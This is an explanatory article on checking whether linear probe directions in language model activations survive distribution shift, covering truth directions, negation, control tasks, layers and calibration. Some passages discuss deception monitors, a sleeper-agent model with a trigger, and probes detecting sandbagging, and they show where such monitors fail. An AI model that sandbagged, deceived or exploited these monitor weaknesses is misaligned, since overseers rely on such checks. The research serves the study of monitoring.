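# Checking that activation subspaces in language models survive distribution shift

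## What an activation subspace is and how one is checked

A large language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of several thousand numbers, then changes that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. An activation is this vector at one layer for one token. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn what information a model holds at a given point in its computation. They have often reported that one direction in the space of activations, or a small set of directions, encodes a concept, such as the truth of a statement, deception, refusal or the assistant persona of a chatbot.

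Every such result rests on a finite set of examples. A direction that separates true from false sentences about cities may encode truth, or it may encode how familiar a phrase is, and the two can look the same on more sentences about cities. They give different results when the text changes. It usually does, because people who use a direction to monitor a model apply it to text they did not have when they fitted it. A difference between the data used to fit a direction and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift.

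### Activations, the residual stream and projection

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of these layers that interpretability researchers now use. A running vector, the residual stream, passes through the whole network, and each module reads from it and adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out normalisation:

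$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Because each module only adds to the stream, information from an early layer can stay there until a later layer uses it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into small subspaces that later layers read. One such subspace in GPT-2 has three dimensions.

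A $k$-dimensional subspace can be represented by a matrix $R$ whose columns are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span it. For an activation $h$, $R^\top h$ gives the $k$ coordinates of $h$ in the subspace, $RR^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace (its projection), and $h - RR^\top h$ is the remainder. For example, if the subspace is spanned by the single direction $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation is $h = (5, 0, 2)$, the coordinate is 3, the projection is $(1.8, 2.4, 0)$ and the remainder is $(3.2, -2.4, 2)$.

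Treating that coordinate as the strength of a concept assumes that the model represents the concept linearly. Barez and colleagues call this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list cases where it fails. They also note that nothing in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes. A concept's direction can therefore point anywhere, so researchers have to estimate it from data.

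### Four estimators

The simplest estimator takes two labelled groups of activations, say from true and from false statements, and subtracts one average from the other: $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

Logistic regression learns the weights that best separate the two groups, and the weight vector serves as the direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that this direction can differ from the concept's even when the data contain no confound. For example, suppose the concept $t$ is 1 or −1 and moves activations along $(1, 0)$, while an unrelated feature $f$ is 3 or −3 and moves them along $(0.5, 1)$. An activation is then $(t + 0.5f,\ f)$. If all four combinations are equally common, the class means differ by $(2, 0)$, which is the direction of the concept. Logistic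 regression without regularisation instead converges to the direction $(1, -0.5)$, because it cancels $f$ and separates the classes perfectly.

Which of the two estimators is better depends on the use. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions classified about as well as the alternatives and had more influence on the model's outputs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared both estimators on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection on new data, and difference of means was better at steering. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the pattern reversed.

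Neither estimator corrects for a real confound. If every true statement in the numerical case has $f = 3$ and every false one has $f = -3$, the class means differ by $(5, 6)$. Logistic regression finds the same direction, and most of that direction comes from $f$. The data contain no information about which of the two features the label was meant to name.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. These directions may have little to do with meaning. When Marks and Tegmark plotted the small model LLaMA-2-7B's activations for number comparisons on the leading components, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the token "eighty".

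Paired differences can be used to estimate the subspace of a nuisance. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a model each input $i$ under two instructions, $a$ and $b$, and computed $h_i^{(a)} - h_i^{(b)}$, which cancels the input and leaves the effect of the instruction. They centred these differences and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which they vary most. With the leading directions as the columns of a matrix $E$, they replaced a linear predictor $w$ with $(I - EE^\top)w$ to remove the nuisance. They chose the number of directions by how stable the subspace was across two halves of the data, and the median was eight.

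### Why held-out accuracy proves little

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from activations. Most of the papers discussed here score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed. In the unconfounded version of the numerical case, the direction $(1, 0)$ gives the two kinds of positive example scores of 2.5 and −0.5, and the two kinds of negative example scores of 0.5 and −2.5. The positive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The tilted direction from logistic regression has an AUROC of 1.

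Researchers normally fit a probe on most of a dataset and score it on the rest. A good score on the fitted part is almost no evidence that the probe has found anything, because in $d$ dimensions a flat boundary can separate $d + 1$ points in general position however they are labeled. One of the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* has 354 statements, and the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so some direction will separate those statements perfectly whether they are labeled by truth or at random. A probe fitted to random labels will score about at chance on the held-out part, because random labels give no basis for predicting new ones. But a probe that relies on a regularity that accompanies the label throughout the dataset can still score well, since the held-out part contains the same regularity.

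Sometimes two classes of activations lie so far apart that the choice of direction hardly matters. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived a direction from contrast pairs unrelated to the trigger, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. The direction still identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. They attribute this to the gap between triggered and untriggered activations, which is wide enough to remain after projection onto many directions. Such a gap makes detection easier, but it also means that a direction can detect the behaviour well without representing what its name suggests.

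Bajwa and Poesio give clearer examples of held-out scores that overstate how well a probe works on other data. Three of their five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. On a set of role-played scenarios, where the lie is in the answer rather than the system prompt, the best probe reached 0.706. A probe for high-stakes situations fell from 0.993 on synthetic prompts to 0.774 on real conversations.

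Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data allow a rough estimate of how well a probe could score by detecting only agreement with the user. Every sycophantic reply agrees with the user, as do the 29% of candid replies where the user was right. Detecting agreement alone would therefore give an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.86. The best probe scored 0.976 on held-out data of the same kind, so it must have detected something besides agreement. On arithmetic questions, a new subject in the same template, the best score was 0.879, and agreement could account for nearly all of that if the proportions are similar. Bajwa and Poesio list the lack of a check for this shortcut among their limitations.

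### Control tasks and control subspaces

A probe may learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model's activations encode. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem in probes that predict parts of speech from the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag for all occurrences of the word. In "the dog chased the cat", "the" might be tagged as a verb both times, "dog" as an adverb and "chased" as a noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

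| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by accuracy alone, but the large MLP can memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but clearly more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

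*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the design of control tasks. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same label. A control task is therefore an odd comparison for a task about language, because the best model for it just memorises each word's label.

A more serious problem for activation subspaces is that a probe can be highly selective without having found the intended property, although Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes it. Suppose the deceptive answers in a dataset are longer than the honest ones. A probe that picks up length will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, because random labels are unrelated to both length and deception.

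A control can test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run lets the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain their performance.

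A whole subspace can also be compared with a control subspace, which has the same number of dimensions but should not carry the concept. Researchers draw the control at random, fit it to shuffled labels, or fit it to a different concept. A random subspace is a weak control because removing it will rarely change anything. In 4,096 dimensions, a random eight-dimensional subspace holds on average about 0.2% of the variance of the activations. Jang and colleagues therefore also tried removing the leading directions of overall variation and the directions that best identify the instruction. Neither restored their predictor's performance under new instructions, but removing the subspace derived from paired differences did.

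### Kinds of shift and the three checks

Each kind of shift breaks the link between the label and some shortcuts while it leaves others in place.

| Shift | Example | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | cities to companies | vocabulary of one subject |
| Negation | "is in" to "is not in" | familiarity of a phrase |
| Answer format | Yes/No to A/B, or "No" now meaning "correct" | the answer word about to follow |
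| Natural or programming language | English to French, Python to C | words and syntax of one language |
| Input length | one sentence to a long conversation | a cue at a fixed place in short texts |
| Type of behaviour | a role-played lie to hidden insider trading | props of one scenario |

Negation is a sensitive test because it can reverse the sign of a correlation. Marks and Tegmark report that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain sentences about cities and at −0.63 when those sentences contain "not".

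Researchers check a subspace against such shortcuts in three ways: by downstream agreement, by format stability and by transfer.

**Downstream agreement** is a check of the subspace against something that wasn't used to fit it. The predictive version tests whether the projection onto the subspace predicts what the model does next, for instance whether the model tends to print "Yes" when the score for "the answer is correct" is high. A clear match shows that the projection is connected to the model's behaviour, but both could still depend on some third factor.

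The interventional form changes the activation within the subspace and then runs the rest of the model. Researchers can add a multiple of the direction (steering), erase the direction with $\tilde h = h - rr^\top h$, or replace the part of one input's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another input (an interchange intervention). Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interchange interventions to learn a subspace. If the output changes as predicted and control subspaces have no such effect, later layers probably use the information. Jang and colleagues added their judgment direction at a middle layer and shifted the model's preference for the answer meaning "correct" by 2.39 logits per unit under a Yes/No format. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect.

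Interventions can mislead whether or not behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not prove that the model ignores the information, because it may hold a second copy, and that steering that does change behaviour may work through an unintended pathway. The result also depends on which output is measured. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama along a high-stakes direction while it read real conversations. The model's yes-or-no answer about the stakes moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between low-stakes and high-stakes texts. The replies it wrote under the same steering hardly changed, going from 1.67 to 2.38 on a judge's ten-point scale.

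A **format stability** check tests whether the subspace, or its reading, stays the same when the prompt or answer format changes but the content does not. It can rule out that the direction encodes the word the model is about to output. A predictor that Jang and colleagues fitted on Yes/No answers scored on average within 0.009 AUROC of predictors fitted directly on lettered or full-sentence answers. Researchers can also estimate the subspace separately for each format and measure the principal angles between the resulting subspaces. The check does not detect shortcuts in the content, such as topic.

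**Transfer** is a fixed probe's performance on shifted data. It can rule out any shortcut that the shift has broken, and how much it rules out depends on the size of the shift. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's output is reliable and tested them under five degrees of shift. They scored the probes from 0 for chance to 1 for an ideal ranking. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on middle-layer activations and a probe on attention patterns both scored 0.63 without any shift. They scored 0.46 and 0.17 when the training data came from a mix of other datasets, and 0.32 and 0.08 when it came from a single dataset for a different task. The model's own output probabilities, which need no training, scored 0.57 throughout. Testing only on unshifted data would therefore have shown the two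 probes tied and ahead of this baseline.

### Three failures that look alike

When a probe does badly on new data, the model may not represent the concept in that data at all, or it may represent the concept along a different direction from the fitted one. Alternatively, the fitted direction may still rank the examples well, but with all the scores shifted, so that the old threshold no longer separates the classes well.

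When a probe fails on new data, researchers train a second probe on labelled examples from that data to check whether the concept can still be detected. If the second probe succeeds, the activations contain usable information that the first probe's direction did not capture. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a deception probe on role-played lies told by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.606 on "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on purpose. A probe fitted on the sandbagging data reached 0.869, even though it could use only the 100 leading principal components of the role-play activations. On reports about insider trading, the figures were 0.706 and 0.936. Stacey and colleagues found the same pattern for reliability, where probes worked well when trained and tested within each dataset.

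The target-fitted probe has passed a test only on the kind of data it was fitted to, so the points above about held-out accuracy apply to it too. Its score of 0.869 shows that something in the activations separates the two classes of sandbagging transcripts, but this may be a cue peculiar to those transcripts. The probe therefore needs shortcut controls and a test on another shifted dataset, just as the original direction did.

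A target-fitted probe that fails is even harder to interpret. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a linear probe can fail to recover concepts even when a model represents them as linear mixtures. This happens under superposition, when the model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, and recovering the concepts then requires a nonlinear method. Too few labelled examples can also make the probe fail. Low scores from both probes therefore make absence plausible but don't prove it.

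AUROC doesn't detect a change in the best threshold, so that needs a separate test. If the new data add the same vector $c$ to every activation, each score changes from $r^\top h$ to $r^\top h + r^\top c$. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a fixed threshold may now flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors, uses the term calibration transfer for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false alarm rate when harmless traffic changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested malicious-prompt classifiers on datasets left out of training. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.793. The best threshold was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848.

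Someone who checks only accuracy could mistake such a drop for a lost concept, and AUROC would not show the drop at all. A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many positive cases, even before any threshold has moved. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable features reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the positive cases at a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. A moved threshold is the easiest of the three failures to repair, because scores on a sample of the new harmless traffic are enough to set a new threshold for a given rate of false alarms, whereas a missed concept requires a new direction.

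## Truth directions under negation, new prompts and noisy text

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that a small neural network could classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 short statements, about half of them true, on six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They trained the network on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that the vocabulary of one subject would not help it, and it still did well. Marks and Tegmark then found that a linear probe could do the same, which suggested that a single direction in activation space encodes truth regardless of subject.

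### Probes that reverse on "not"

Nearly all of Azaria and Mitchell's statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether such probes still work on negated statements. They rebuilt the probes on the 60-layer LLaMA 30B, added a dataset about capital cities and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. Then they negated statements from two of the datasets, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. "Extra training" means the training data also included the affirmative statements on the tested subject and negated statements on the other subject.

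| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give 50%. Without the extra training, five of the six probes did worse than that. An accuracy of 37% means that whatever the probe picked up tends to give the wrong answer when the sentence contains a "not", since reversing all its answers would give 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general data.

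The results after extra training may have been weak simply because the training data had too few negated statements. In the test on negated facts, the 550 negated statements about companies made up only about 3% of that data, and a four-layer network can fit so few sentences as exceptions. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves expected more negated examples to give better probes. Marks and Tegmark did get a linear probe to transfer to negated statements on new topics by training it on affirmative and negated statements about one topic. It remained unclear whether that probe's direction was a single truth direction or a compromise between several.

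### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with a model that has two truth directions. They approximate the activation $a$ of a statement from dataset $i$ as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for the dataset, which contains only affirmative or only negated statements on one topic. The label $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both polarities. Along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but true negated statements score lower than false ones.

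The product $\tau p$ is the truth value of the sentence with any "not" removed. It is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". Loosely, it represents whether the city and the country belong together, which a model could work out from the association between the two names without processing the negation.

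To see how this produces the failure, suppose that an activation's first coordinate is its position along the general truth direction and its second is its position along the polarity-sensitive direction, after subtracting the dataset averages.

| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
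| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

On the affirmative statements alone, the class means differ by (2, 4), so the fitted direction is (1, 2). This direction ranks every affirmative pair correctly but reverses every negated pair, so its AUROC on the negated statements is 0. If the training data contain both polarities, the second coordinate averages out, the class means differ by (2, 0), and the fitted direction (1, 0) separates true from false in all four cases. On a test set that mixes the two polarities, the direction (1, 2) ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. A reader could take that for a mediocre probe and miss the inversion.

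The inversion isn't inevitable. A difference-of-means direction fitted on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated statements differ along $t_G - t_P$. Their product is

$$(t_G + t_P)^\top (t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

In the example this is 1 − 4 = −3, so the ranking reverses. If the two vectors had the same length, the product would be 0 and the probe would score about at chance on negations. If $t_G$ were the longer vector, the probe would transfer. Whether the probe fails on negated sentences therefore depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors at the probed layer.

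Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions by least squares on activations from layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They chose that layer because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. They held out each of six topics in turn and tested the directions on it. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones. Results were similar for five other models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families.

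To test whether two dimensions are enough, they averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements in each dataset, then ran PCA on the averages. One component explained about 60% of the variance when the datasets contained only affirmative statements. When they added negated statements, the first two components together explained more than 60% and matched $t_G$ and $t_P$ with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97. No further large component appeared when they added statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements in German.

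This evidence for exactly two dimensions is weaker than it looks. Six topics give only six independent averages per type of statement, because in a balanced dataset the true and false averages lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the centre. Averaging also removes most of the variation, and in the raw activations the two components explain about 10% of the variance. Bürger and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace and fitted new directions to what was left. A direction fitted on statements about cities still separated those statements but did not transfer to other topics, so it had probably captured something specific to cities. But when they added "and" statements to the training data, the new direction did transfer to "and" and "or" statements on other topics. Some truth-related structure that topics share must therefore lie outside the subspace, and they claim only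 that truth has at least two dimensions.

Their classifier projects an activation onto $t_G$ and adjusts the threshold for polarity. They trained it on simple factual statements and tested it on the model's replies in role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent asked about termites. It classified 104 clear lies and clear truthful replies with 94% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The general direction ranked these replies almost perfectly, and most of the errors were lies that fell on the truthful side of the threshold. Similarly, the AUROC on statements about cities was 1.0, but the classifier still labelled about 200 false statements as true.

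In the role-play test, the model lied mostly in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie, so a probe could succeed by detecting the reason instead of the lie. Bürger and colleagues could only partly check for this confound, because the model gave only six honest replies in such scenarios. Their classifier classified 82% of those replies as honest, on average across training runs. Results were worse in a later role-play test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many of eight earlier probes fail when a model adopts a persona with false beliefs.

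### The same probe at different layers

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a linear probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They also built a series of tasks that require more and more steps to verify.

| Task | What the model must verify | Example |
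|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | one negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | It is the case both that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | a count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
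| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probe fitted on F0 ranked held-out F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, the same probe had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers this inversion disappeared and the probe transferred well. Held-out accuracy was near its ceiling in both sets of layers, so it could not be used to choose between them.

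Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explains. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more, and the polarity-sensitive direction's share was falling. These shares grow with the squared lengths of the two vectors, so the formula above predicts inversion at layer 7, roughly chance accuracy at layer 12 and transfer in later layers. The inversion in layers 4 to 10 and the later transfer fit this prediction, as does Bürger and colleagues' plot for layer 12 of a closely related model, where negated true and false statements overlap along the affirmative direction instead of swapping places.

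Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Their measurements agree with those of Bürger and colleagues at layer 12, where the two overlap, so they disagree about how far the earlier result extends. At layer 12, a probe fitted on both affirmative and negated statements can find a direction that tracks truth regardless of polarity. In later layers, even a probe fitted only on affirmative statements about cities will find a direction close to it.

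An AUROC near 1 on F0 and near 0 on F1 requires a direction that encodes whether the city and the country belong together, so their statement that probes at early layers mainly capture sentence polarity is imprecise. A direction that encoded only whether a sentence contains "not" would have an AUROC of 0.5 on both sets, because all the sentences in each set have the same polarity. The layer-by-layer results are what one would expect if the model first retrieves the association and takes the "not" into account some layers later, although nobody in this exchange intervened on the activations to test that order.

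The right layer also depends on the task. Probes for F0 to F3 reached almost perfect held-out scores in early to middle layers, whereas probes for the longer counts and for arithmetic improved only in later layers. At layer 12, the probe for single arithmetic operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on its own task. Bürger and colleagues chose their layer by the distance between the classes relative to their spread, and this statistic peaked at different layers for different tasks. A layer chosen using statements about cities may therefore be too early for other material.

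### A question before the statement

In the experiments above, Poulis and colleagues gave the model a bare statement and read the activation at its final full stop. They also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it, and fitted new probes at the colon. For F0 to F2, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. Differently worded instructions, such as a request for "TRUE or FALSE", gave directions closely aligned with one another. The direction therefore passes a strict check of format stability between questions, but not between bare statements and questions.

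The question causes only part of the change. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the final colon with a full stop, the direction hardly moved. When they dropped "Answer:" but kept the question, the direction returned to nearly that of the bare statement. They also kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with either "Read the following sentence" or the meaningless "Green table running bright". The resulting directions had low similarity to the bare one in most layers, although not as low as with a real question. Much of the change therefore seems to come from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to answer. Jang and colleagues estimated and removed an effect of this kind by taking the difference between activations under two instructions.

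A probe can still work on new data when its direction is perpendicular to the one fitted there. If true and false statements differ along (1, 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them even though they are perpendicular, so transfer has to be tested separately. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes fitted on bare statements to statements inside the question, the accuracy of the F0 and F1 probes dropped sharply at particular layers, the F3 to F5 probes did much worse throughout, and the arithmetic probes lost some accuracy but did not collapse.

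In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking the model to judge correctness helped some probes generalize. At layer 25, probes fitted on single arithmetic operations transferred to F0–F2 with a mean AUROC of 0.96 on bare statements and 1.0 with instructions. Probes fitted on two operations transferred weakly on bare statements but reached 0.96 with instructions. Meaningless and neutral control prompts did not produce this gain, so it seems to depend on the request to judge correctness. In the Gemma models, the gain was largest for probes fitted on counting tasks, so it is hard to predict which pairs of tasks an instruction will help.

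### Statements that take more steps to verify

Instructions did not help probes transfer to the harder tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted on F3, the count over two cities, had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, the count over five. A probe fitted on F4 itself reached 0.82, so the activations contain a usable signal for the longer count, but the F3 direction misses most of it. Transfer fails differently on negation, where the probe separates true from false statements well but ranks them in reverse order.

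F3 may not have required counting. The claim that exactly two of two listed cities are in France is true if both are, so a model can verify it as it would verify two facts joined by "and". Poulis and colleagues tested longer lists to find where the difficulty begins. Probes fitted and tested on the same task scored lower once the list had three cities, but hardly any lower with four or five, which suggests that the obstacle is counting rather than list length. A similar decline appeared in arithmetic, where a probe fitted on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

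Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that harder statements are also longer, so they cannot rule out an effect of length, although the flat scores from three to five cities are evidence against a simple length effect. They also did not record whether the models could verify the statements when asked. They take the score of 0.82 as a sign that the model can do the task, but a probe can reach that score by reading information the model never uses. If the model often miscounts, a probe for the model's verdict would disagree with the correct labels, and its AUROC would fall for reasons unrelated to truth directions.

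Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar limit for a direction that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They computed it as a difference of means from activations at the end of trivia questions, before the model had written anything. The direction transferred to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. It also transferred to sums such as 5 plus 2, where it beat the best baseline by 28 to 39 points of AUROC. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take several steps, it stayed near chance no matter how much trivia they used to fit it. Since it worked on simple sums, arithmetic alone cannot explain the failure. This is only indirect evidence about truth directions, because the direction predicts whether the model will answer correctly rather than whether a statement it has read is true.

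### Typos, word order and translation

When a fixed probe fails on new text, the activations may still separate true from false statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by using target-fitted probes, which are both fitted and tested on the perturbed statements. If such a probe does worse than one fitted and tested on the original statements, the perturbed activations must be harder to separate, at least for that type of probe at that layer.

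The researchers inserted one to five typos per statement, or a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters. They also negated statements with a software library, rearranged clauses into the word order of the film character Yoda, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They used ten models and four datasets. One dataset was Azaria and Mitchell's, which the researchers call True-False. For the other three, which include MMLU's exam questions, they joined each question to one of its candidate answers and asked whether the pair was correct. On each version, they fitted a linear probe and a small neural network. They also prompted the model to say whether the statement was correct and used the probability of its answer.

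To compare such different perturbations on one scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model itself. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\Big)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16. A high perplexity suggests that the model saw little text of this kind in training. For each dataset and model, a straight line was then fitted to predict the probe's AUROC from the average perplexity of each version, and its slope was used as the measure of robustness. A slope of zero means the probe separates true from false equally well on familiar and unfamiliar text, and a steep negative slope means it gets worse quickly as the text becomes less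 familiar.

With the neural-network probe, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −0.43 on True-False and −1.76 on MMLU. On the original text of True-False, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Most other models also had negative slopes, and the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, had some of the steepest. The two Gemma-3 models were exceptions. With the neural-network probe, their slopes on MMLU were slightly positive and within the margin of error, so the claim that representations degrade in every model is too broad. With the linear probe, all four slopes for Gemma-3 4B were 0.00. A slope of zero could mean that the representations are robust or that the probe did not work even on the original text.

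The slopes are good only for rough comparisons. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a slope with both variables standardised equals the correlation between them and cannot go below −1, so the value of −1.76 is not a correlation. Nor does it measure how much AUROC falls for a given typo. The slope also gets steeper when the same loss of AUROC goes with a smaller rise in perplexity. Three of the eleven MMLU topics behind the −1.76 are history subjects, with statements more than ten times as long as those on anatomy or geography. These three have slopes of about −2, while several topics with short statements stay above −0.6. Weak probes can make the slope shallower. Virology has a slope of only −0.05, but its AUROC on the original text is 0.59, already close to the chance level of 0.5.

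Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in the standard test, to check whether the decline arose because the model had never learned many of these facts. The AUROC was higher on this subset but declined at least as fast. The neural-network probe had a slope of −0.67 on the subset and −0.53 on all questions. Gaps in the model's knowledge therefore don't explain the decline. But the model's correct answers were to the unperturbed questions, so the check cannot show that it could still identify the facts after the perturbation.

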